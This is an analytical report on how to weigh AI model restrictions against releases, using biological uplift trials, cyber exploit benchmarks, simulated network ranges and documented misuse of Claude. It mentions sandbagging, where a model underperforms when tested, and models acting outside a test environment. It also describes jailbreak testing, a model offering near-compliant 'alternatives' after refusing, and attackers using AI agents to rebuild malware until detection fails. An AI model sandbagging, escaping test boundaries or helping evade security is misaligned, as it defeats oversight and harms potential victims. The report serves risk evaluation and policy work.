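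Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have jointly proposed a way to grade such signs. Their method would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily people can find it. Officials could use these scores to explain how serious a jailbreak was without publishing the technique. The scores would not measure how much harm an attack might do, so the assessor would still have to estimate *H*.

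The length of a restriction matters too. Suppose a reported bypass has a 1% chance of being serious, and that if it is serious, leaving the model up would cause $10 billion of harm on average. The expected harm is $100 million. If suspension costs $10 million a day and testing takes three days, a pause for testing costs $30 million and is worth it. If the tests show that the bypass is harmless, each further day of suspension costs $10 million and prevents no harm. An 18-day suspension would cost $180 million, more than the expected harm.

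Restricting a model can also increase danger. The security experts argued that suspending Fable 5 took a tool away from people trying to fix flaws before attackers found them. An assessor who counts unspecified harms from releasing a model should also count those from withdrawing it, such as a break-in through a flaw that defenders would otherwise have fixed.

### Can a vague hazard count when a vague estimate does not?

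In June, the government publicly cited a danger without explaining how the harm would happen. Anthropic also named no pathway to harm when it claimed that its safeguards made Fable 5's overall risk comparable to that of models already in use. It seems to be a double standard to accept the government's claim as a reason for restriction but reject Anthropic's as a reason for release because it names no pathway.

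Evidence of one serious hazard can justify restricting a model, because total risk is a sum and a single large term is enough to make it large. Justifying a release requires showing that the total is small, which means putting an upper limit on every term, including the unlisted risk *U*, so evidence that one pathway is safe is not enough. This difference helps the precautionary side only if it has evidence that some term is large, and an assessor who merely can't rule out a hazard has not provided that evidence.

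The other proposed reason is that a developer can later release a model it wrongly withheld, but may be unable to undo the harm from a wrong release. This argument is strongest for open weights. According to AI News, companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM backed an industry letter conceding that developers can't control or recall weights once they release them. The signatories still oppose a ban because defenders need capable models too. That benefit may be large enough to justify a release, but it doesn't make a mistaken release easier to correct.

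A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within about five hours of receiving the letter. If withdrawing a hosted model at the first sign of trouble prevented 80% of the harm, the probability needed to justify a restriction in the $200 billion row of the table would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. It would stay at 1 in 1,000 for open weights, which can't be withdrawn, so a developer would need stronger evidence of safety to release the weights than to offer the same model online.

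The 80% figure would be far too optimistic for some biological attacks. Someone could get the model's help in spring and do nothing visible until autumn, and withdrawing the model would not erase what they had already learned from it. Hosted models can also become impossible to recall if someone steals the weights.

Restrictions aren't fully reversible either. A research team doesn't get back the months it spent without a useful model, and Lutnick's licence requirement was to last "until further notice". A short pause can be justified on weaker evidence than a release because it is easier to reverse, but this justification weakens as the pause goes on. A government could therefore make an emergency suspension expire after, say, ten days unless officials had shown qualified reviewers a credible pathway to harm or a test result that other available models could not match.

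## Do biological evaluations and uplift studies predict real harm?

Anyone who uses a biological test to decide whether to release or restrict a model must infer from the result what an attacker could do with the model. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks the evidence from least to most convincing: arguments from first principles, computer-based evaluations, uplift studies in real laboratories, and finally actual attacks and near misses.

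Stronger evidence costs much more. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and far less to run again, while a large laboratory trial costs millions, so researchers can't repeat one for every new model. Even a laboratory trial doesn't measure risk directly. According to *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, inferring a change in risk requires a threat model that specifies the actor, the setting and the pathway, as well as evidence that the AI model weakens a bottleneck on that pathway or makes the harm worse.

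### Question sets

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, one of the most common benchmarks, has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, often with images. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

The experts' low score partly reflects the test conditions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the experts had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each and could not ask colleagues. A virologist whose experiment has failed usually has days to think about it and colleagues to consult. Outscoring experts in an exam is therefore weaker evidence of a model's practical ability than outperforming them in a laboratory.

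The leading models now easily outscore experts on tests of biological knowledge. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, and the model beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks. It scored about 54% on the virology test, about 60% on standard molecular biology methods, and 68% on World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Comparisons with individual experts need some care because experts often answer only part of a benchmark. In SecureBio's earlier test of GPT-5.5, one person beat the model on World Class Bio after answering two questions.

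A model's scores also depend on its version and settings. In April, SecureBio measured 53% on World Class Bio for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, but its later comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. NTI warns that changing settings such as reasoning effort, which reports do not always disclose, can alter the same model's score.

Epoch AI argued in June 2025 that low scores on such tests are a good sign that a model adds little risk, while high scores are ambiguous. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model could seriously help an amateur. If 95% of models with that ability pass the benchmark, and 60% of models without it also pass, then a fail lowers the assessor's estimate to 5%, but a pass raises it only to 40%. Benchmarks have therefore become less useful now that the leading models pass them.

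A high benchmark score is ambiguous because many questions are only loosely related to what an attacker does. One common benchmark tests whether models can find artificial errors inserted into public laboratory protocols, but Epoch AI notes that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. The Frontier Model Forum separates tests of general biological knowledge from tests of the hazardous knowledge needed for a particular step, and only the second kind is tied to a pathway to harm. Epoch AI considers the virology test the most informative of the common benchmarks because it targets practical know-how, but remains sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions.

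Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on high-concern human pathogens but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. If a model answers a tenth of the questions and gets 70% of those right, it scores 7% if refusals count as wrong answers and 70% if the tester excludes them. The 7% reflects both the model's knowledge and its safeguards, while the 70% covers only the questions it answered, which may not be typical.

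Even a perfect test of a model's knowledge would predict real harm only if the attacker lacked that knowledge, asked the right question, recognised a good answer and could act on it. Laboratory results are also messier than exam questions. OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026, in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. The company noted that existing benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday data.

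### Longer tasks and questioning by experts

In agentic tests, the model plans and completes a piece of work with software tools. SecureBio's tasks include designing DNA fragments, programming a laboratory robot and rebuilding a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. In the rebuilding task, GPT-5.6 Sol's versions reached 82% of the originals' published performance on average. These tasks are closer to real work than an exam is, but the model does all of them on a computer.

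Anthropic's long virology tasks test whether a model can design a workflow and its laboratory protocols from end to end. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.912 on one of them, above Anthropic's 0.8 threshold for concern. That score is the best of five attempts, which can be much higher than the score of a typical attempt. For example, a model that succeeds in 40% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in five about 92% of the time. An attacker benefits from the extra attempts only if they can tell which of the five answers is right, and a novice often can't.

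Agentic scores can also be too low. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model plan and use outside tools, can make a model more capable and lead it to give help it would otherwise refuse. SecureBio saw a related problem in GPT-5.5, which often declined a protein-design task and then offered an "alternative" that met many of the task's criteria. A tester who counted those replies as refusals would have overestimated the model's safeguards.

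In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model and follow up on its answers. Deloitte's staff spent three days doing this with Claude Opus 4. They found that the model increased risk in parts of the pathway to a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many actors from succeeding. Three SecureBio scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5. When they gave it a research aim and a set of samples, it proposed experiments that largely matched those in a completed but unpublished study. This took judgement that would be hard to test with multiple-choice questions.

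Red-teaming has no control group, so it can't show how much of the work the specialists could have done without the model. The specialists also know what to ask, while novices may get less help from the model because they ask vaguer questions and miss its mistakes. People with partial expertise might gain the most. SecureBio thought GPT-5.5's tendency to discuss concepts but withhold practical details probably limited its help to novices, though the conceptual discussion might still help experienced actors choose a research direction.

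### What Anthropic's planning trial measured

An uplift trial adds a control group. For example, Anthropic's two-day planning trial compared plans written with Claude Opus 4, with the weaker Sonnet 4, and with only the internet.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |
| Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards | about 70% | 2.8 |

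The ratio of 2.53 compares marks for written plans, not the chances of a successful attack with and without Opus 4. Every plan contained critical failures, and if each of those would have stopped an attack, none of the plans would have worked. A plan marked at 63% is still much closer to complete than one marked at 25%, and a modest improvement in the model or some help from a specialist might fix the remaining failures.

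A ratio also depends on how well the control group does. Opus 4 raised the average score by 38 percentage points. The same gain over a control group that scored 50% would have given a ratio of only 1.76. And if scores are capped at 100%, no model could exceed a ratio of 4 with this control group. Epoch AI noticed that Anthropic had also linked "significant additional risk" to a ratio of 5, which would require a score of 125%. Anthropic had not published the marking scheme, and Epoch AI could not tell where the company's thresholds came from.

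Opus 4's result was below the threshold by less than the uncertainty in the measurement. Its score of 63%, give or take 13 points, gives a range of 50% to 76%, or a ratio to the control score of about 2 to 3 if the control score is exact. The threshold of 2.8 falls inside that range, so Opus 4's true ratio could be on either side of it. Anthropic's decision to add the stronger safeguards anyway was sensible given this result. For Sonnet 4, even the top of the range gives a ratio of 2.1, which supports Anthropic's decision to treat it differently.

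An assessor who infers real-world risk from these scores has to assume that better plans lead to more successful attacks, that performance in two days of planning predicts performance over months of work, and that the volunteers resemble attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to infer from strong test results how much Claude would help someone complete a complex project over months.

Zhang and colleagues gave novices a wider range of problems. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds worked on written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI models. Another 47, with scientific training and programming experience, mostly did one long computing task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three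 of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison.

This is strong evidence that models help novices answer hard biology questions, because the interval is well above 1 and the tasks varied. But the participants did no laboratory work, and the results changed a great deal when researchers studied the same question in a laboratory.

### Laboratory trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model completed the three-day task, compared with one of the five without it.

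If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about a quarter of the time. The researchers helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what people could do alone. After a second attempt, four people in the model group had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three for the control group, but it also reports that only one more person in that group succeeded on the second attempt, which would make the total two.

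The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. An earlier version of the study used a ChatGPT model that could handle video and audio, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this error, but participants found its answers so detailed that reading them slowed the work. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should describe how people succeed or fail at each stage instead of looking for statistical significance.

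The largest laboratory trial so far was much better able to measure an effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

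The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). On this measure, the models made no detectable difference.

With so few successes, however, the trial could not rule out a large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the control group's actual success rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If the control group's 6.6% is taken as exact, the upper end would mean that about 17% of people with models could complete the core tasks. That is roughly 11 percentage points above the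 control group, so the trial could not quite exclude the 10-point increase in the worked example by Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices can do a task with only the internet, the best estimate is that about 14 could do it with AI models, with a range from 7 to 26. The data are therefore compatible with AI models raising the success rate, lowering it or having no effect, though the researchers put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%.

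The estimate for one task also doesn't give the effect on a whole attack. If each of three independent steps became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, success on all three would become 2.9 times as likely. The same statistical model gave a ratio of only 1.32 for the core sequence (interval 0.69 to 2.35), so the gains apparently did not multiply.

Partial progress was easier to detect. The model group had a higher success rate than the control group at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The difference was clearest for growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and the model group finished about six days sooner on average. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn this kind of progress into success, or the models might only help people reach the stage where they fail.

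The control group's 55.3% also shows that Romero-Severson and colleagues go too far in playing down formal comparisons. Someone who had watched only the people with models, and seen more than two-thirds of them learn to grow cells, could easily have attributed most of that success to the models.

### Why the results go out of date

By November 2026, the models in all four trials were at least a year old, and most were considerably older.

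| Trial | Main models | Age in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's planning trial | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 18 months |
| Zhang and colleagues | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4 | 18 months or more |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | o1 | 23 months |
| Hong and colleagues | o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 near the end | 18 months or more for most, about 15 for the newest |

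A trial's age matters a great deal if it found little uplift, but less if it found substantial uplift, because a newer and more capable model will probably help at least as much. Anthropic reserves its own planning trial for models below the frontier, where the result can determine whether lighter safeguards are enough, so that trial does not provide current evidence on frontier models.

SecureBio and the research organisation RAND looked for a cheaper way to update the laboratory result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the transcripts of Hong and colleagues' participants and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. The next generation of models gave more accurate advice. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model recommended the right fragments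 and method.

This makes the trial much less reassuring about current models. If participants failed partly because of bad advice, better advice should help some of them. A transcript study can't show how many, because nobody carries out the new advice, and people who got past the DNA step might have failed at the next one. SecureBio hopes to use such comparisons to find "correlates of uplift", meaning benchmark results that reliably track success in the laboratory. A few expensive trials could then make the scores of many later models easier to interpret.

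### Disputes that the scores leave open

*Tacit knowledge* is practical know-how that is hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. Many biologists regard it as a strong barrier. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells "and hoping it will produce a virus". Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that novices needed to see techniques as well as read about them.

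Jia, Bostock and Mak reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so society should not rely on inexperience for protection. The trial partly supports them. Growing cells was expected to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the control group managed it without one. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models recommended the wrong sequences and materials for it. Tacit knowledge still matters, but at least one barrier in the trial was a lack of correct information, which better models can provide.

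How well uplift studies predict real harm also depends on who the attacker is. All the trials studied novices or people with little relevant training, partly because developers' thresholds concern such people. SecureBio expects the first people to misuse AI for a biological attack to be "almost capable" of it already. AI might help them more than it helps novices, or less, and trials of novices can't show which. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* adds that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. A lack of skill is evidently not the only thing that prevents attacks, and no uplift trial measures motive.

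Every trial also uses proxy tasks, which can overstate or understate the real risk. Hong and colleagues' trial was easier than a real attack in some ways because they supplied a fully equipped laboratory and its materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. They also simplified some tasks and did not require participants to join them into one continuous process. But an attacker may have more than the trial's eight weeks and a stronger reason to keep going than a paid volunteer. Most evaluations also concentrate on making a biological agent and barely cover the practical organisation of an attack, where a model that is good at planning might help.

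*Elicitation* means getting the best performance out of a model, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so some novices had evidently ignored or spoiled good answers. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would not have been enough. Researchers could train participants better, but they would then be measuring the risk from more skilled attackers.

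Automated tests are also vulnerable to sandbagging, in which a model detects that it is being tested and performs below its ability. Repeating the test does not help, because averaging reduces random error but not consistent underperformance. Human trials are probably less vulnerable, since a novice's questions about a failed experiment look much like any student's. SecureBio considers the problem unsolved and regards most evaluation scores as a lower limit on what a model can do.

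### Which view the evidence supports

These results give little support to the view that an overall estimate is enough to justify release. A developer can no longer use knowledge tests to show that its model is incapable and so set an upper limit on biological risk, because the best models beat the experts. The large laboratory trial can't replace those tests, because it covers one kind of actor and one workflow, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A developer can still argue that its safeguards keep the total risk low, but that argument depends on tests of the safeguards.

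The evidence best supports those who want developers to name harm pathways. The trial's control group results undermine any "low" risk rating that assumes novices cannot grow cells, and the improved advice from 2026 models undermines any that assumes models give poor advice about DNA. Outsiders can apply these findings only if they know which assumption a developer made. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* called in 2024 for more precise threat models and for trials with clear controls and realistic conditions. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly found in practice that "uplift" was too vague to measure until they had specified an attacker and a goal.

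Naming a pathway doesn't supply the missing numbers. An assessor who put the laboratory trial into a pathway model would have to enter a range of effects, from slightly reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it, and the final estimate would be at least as uncertain.

There is also some support for confidential review, because the published success rates could not show why novices failed. Specialists found the reason by reading the transcripts. Much of the transcript material would be unwise to publish in full, but a developer's reviewers could use it to check whether a reassuring result came from a real barrier or from an outdated model's mistakes.

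Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Opus 4, even though the tests did not provide strong evidence that the model could enable an amateur to build a weapon. Later trials do not overturn that judgement, because they have not ruled out substantial uplift and AI models' advice has improved since. The case for withholding a model altogether is weaker, because in the only large laboratory trial, people with AI models completed the core tasks no more often than people without them.

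## Do cyber evaluations predict real harm?

Cyber evaluations avoid the main weakness of biological ones because researchers can safely watch a model carry out the dangerous task itself, such as breaking into a real browser on an isolated computer. Cyberattacks are also common enough for companies and governments to compare a forecast with what happens over the next few months, which nobody can do with engineered epidemics.

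Attackers and defenders need the same skill, which also makes the release decision harder. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that someone who finds a flaw in a program can either exploit it or fix it before an attacker does.

An overall estimate of cyber risk should have a firmer basis than one of biological risk, because it can draw on better tests and a record of real attacks. But so far the tests have improved much more than the record of attacks has.

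### What exploit benchmarks measure

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner did not allow. ExploitGym, a public benchmark, contains 869 known flaws, including some in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model receives a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn these into an exploit that runs code on a remote target. The model gets no credit for partial progress.

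Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's score, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) gives the scores of two specialist models.

| Model | ExploitGym score | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | Critical |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | Critical |

The scores rise with the ratings, but they can't establish that a model is Critical. OpenAI's definition of Critical concerns previously unknown flaws or new strategies for a whole attack, while ExploitGym provides the flaw's location. The score also depends on how much text the model is allowed to produce while it works.

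Models can also memorize old exploits. ExploitBench tests 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that training exposure to past flaws inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw it had memorized.

OpenAI therefore rebuilt the test with flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on the rebuilt test, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports 31.5% for Astra on what appears to be the same test, and 53.5% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The 39.0% and 31.5% scores may reflect different scoring methods, but both suggest that memory contributed to Astra's perfect score on the original test.

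Memorization makes the 100% result a poor measure of a model's skill at new problems. It is a weaker reason to discount the danger, because many computers run old software that nobody has updated, and a memorized exploit still works on them.

### Tests on real software

The most direct evidence for Astra's Critical rating came from attacks on real products in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas about where to look. It could use up to 64 helper agents. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra took control of the operating system from an ordinary user account in less than 12 hours.

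Irregular, an outside security company, gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It failed against every fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) still concluded that offensive use of the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems".

Irregular's result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's, since both Critical definitions require success against hardened targets. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". The Frontier Model Forum found little agreement on what counts as best practice in security, even though several developers use such terms in their thresholds. OpenAI may also have got better performance from the model by giving it more time and helpers. Outsiders can't determine why the results differ, because OpenAI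 withheld the product names and configurations to protect systems that may still have the flaws.

Irregular's later test of GPT-6.2 Astra had the same pattern. Infobae reported that the model found previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system, but did not solve the 15 hardest challenges. Even if those 15 were a fair sample of well-protected systems, the model's true success rate against such systems could still be as high as about 18%.

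### A whole attack on a simulated network

Breaking into one program is usually only part of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to find its own way from a starting point to a goal. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company network and, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, has no planted route through it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

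| Model | Successful runs | Median cost of a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, with a twelfth cut short by a technical fault | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

Twelve successes out of twelve make it likely that GPT-6.2 Astra can beat this network at least 78% of the time. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because AISI ran the same test on the same network each time.

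Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. A real attacker would first have to gain that access. AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

AISI removed the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the result measures Astra's abilities without the protections that ChatGPT users encounter. AISI also ran the test without internet access. It had allowed access in other tests for realism, and OpenAI disclosed that its models had acted outside the test environment.

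### What a sandbox leaves out

In a real company, a security team may notice an intruder and respond. AISI gave this as one reason a model that succeeds in its test might still fail in a real attack. Irregular's results suggest that detection is still an obstacle, and that a model can become much better at breaking in without becoming better at hiding. Astra succeeded in 100% of attempts at Irregular's shorter vulnerability research and exploitation tasks, but in only 52% at tasks that required it to avoid detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

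A sandbox can also make a model look less dangerous than it is, because the tester chooses the target, while most criminals can move on to another company if the first is too hard to attack. Suppose a model can break into only 1% of company networks and fails against every well-protected one. A criminal who tries 2,000 networks would still expect to break into 20. Failure against well-protected targets is therefore much better evidence of low risk from a spy who needs one particular ministry's files than from a criminal who will take anyone's data.

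The UK's National Cyber Security Centre evidently had ordinary companies in mind when it responded to the Zero Energy result. It warned that attackers could compromise some British business networks and advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

Even a test on a realistic simulated network can't measure how many people will attempt an attack or how much damage will follow. The same kind of break-in could expose a mailing list at one company and stop production at another. An assessor needs evidence from outside the test to turn a success rate into an estimate of harm.

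### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after rating it Critical, so the case for release depended on safeguards. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company had already paused some of its training for two weeks while it improved the isolation of its research systems and expanded monitoring.

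At launch, Astra would review code for security problems but not create exploits. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it would offer advanced cyber work first to a group of testers and then through Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders.

The Astra system card distinguishes malicious use by people from unauthorised actions by the model, but these are classes of harm rather than threat pathways. Its cyber capability assessment describes specifically what Astra did to particular kinds of software, but not who would attack, whom they would attack or how much damage they would do. A reader can use the assessment to judge whether Astra is dangerous, but not to identify which attacks the safeguards most need to stop.

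OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, to find and test exploitable flaws, so blocking such work would have defeated the model's purpose. OpenAI instead limited access to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its more permissive tier. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributed the limit to concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

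Customer vetting therefore provided much of the protection that refusals provide for a public model. On a test of remote exploits, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra refused all of them even with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Cyber stayed within the approved scope in 99.93% of tests, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. That is good evidence about whether the model oversteps its instructions, but it doesn't measure the risk that a criminal takes over an approved customer's account. OpenAI added identity checks and account security requirements to address that risk.

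OpenAI's capability thresholds don't show whether it vets customers well enough. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, The Next Web noted that the company's framework covers what a model can do but not who gets access to it. OpenAI had delayed Astra because that model might be Critical, but it could give approved customers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses far fewer requests, because it rated that model only High.

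One test of GPT-6 Cyber did follow a specific scenario. Dragos, which protects industrial systems, tested the model in a mock power plant. The model found two previously unknown flaws in software that engineers use to manage protective electrical equipment, and OpenAI then adjusted the model's safeguards. OpenAI probably could not have learned what to adjust from a general exploit score.

Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol to paying ChatGPT users. Both are rated Critical for cyber. In early tests they resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI made them refuse more high-risk requests. OpenAI acknowledged that this made them less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. According to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI planned to reduce cyber refusals only for people it had separately approved for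 Daybreak Red.

The same passages again divide the danger into "deliberate misuse by malicious actors" and unauthorised actions by models. For AI self-improvement, however, OpenAI describes a specific pathway to harm, in which a model corrupts research that later safety decisions depend on. A public system card can evidently describe how harm would happen without giving attackers instructions.

### How much the safeguards have to do

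In August, OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on a set of security requests. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that the specialist version completed 95% of them and the standard version 1.5%. Differences in skill may explain some of the gap, but most presumably comes from refusals and other guardrails.

When the completion rate is 1.5%, the share of attackers who get help can be higher. If an attacker made 100 requests and each had an independent 1.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 78%. Real requests aren't independent, and the few that succeeded may have been the least harmful. But a developer that relies on safeguards still needs to know how often a persistent attacker gets enough help for a whole attack.

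OpenAI's jailbreak tests come closer to measuring this. In one of them, an automated attacker adapts to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed. Astra did better than earlier models. The test runs Astra without the classifiers that protect the public product, so it probably overstates how easily an outsider could jailbreak that product. It also leaves out attackers who split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests.

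### How attackers have used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides evidence from actual attacks. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Two of the cyber cases show how differently attackers can use the same models.

The first attacker was a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used Claude from reconnaissance through to sorting stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. The human operators mostly refined the instructions. In one intrusion, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

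The second case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work in an operation that collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

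The attackers exploited some software flaws, but they often got in with stolen credentials or by tricking people into granting access. Anthropic argues that commentators pay too much attention to AI developing exploits and too little to the speed and breadth it adds at every other stage of an attack. These cases support that argument. A model that scores badly on ExploitGym could still be very useful to someone who already has passwords from a million apps and needs to sort them.

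Anthropic found malicious cyber activity on Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but none on Fable and Mythos, the more capable models that cause the most concern. A developer that focuses on whether its newest model has crossed a threshold could therefore miss much of the harm its older models are already doing.

Developers' policies had named the general kind of attack but not most of the details. Anthropic's cyber threshold lists extensive network intrusions as examples of "destructive" attacks, but these attackers mainly stole data. OpenAI's High threshold covers automating whole operations. The Frontier Model Forum noted in February that most thresholds concern help for unskilled attackers and generally do not address highly skilled, well-funded groups, which the Russian operators appear to be. Anthropic's February risk assessment had no separate category for cyber misuse.

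The company could have included an attack pathway based on the largely automated espionage campaign it reported in November 2025. By September, it had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated. That published pathway was a better guide to the 2026 attacks than a benchmark score would have been.

However, detected misuse is a biased sample. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so an attacker who uses an open-weight model on their own computer never appears in its data. The most careful attackers are probably the hardest to detect. Anthropic also chose to publish the most notable and novel cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse". Without a control group, nobody can tell how many of the same attacks would have succeeded without AI.

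The absence of cases involving Fable and Mythos is weak evidence for the same reason. The safeguards may have worked, but few people had access to Mythos, and the public had used Fable 5 for only about nine weeks by the end of August. If ten serious cases had occurred and Anthropic had a 10% chance of detecting each, there would be about a 35% chance that it found none.

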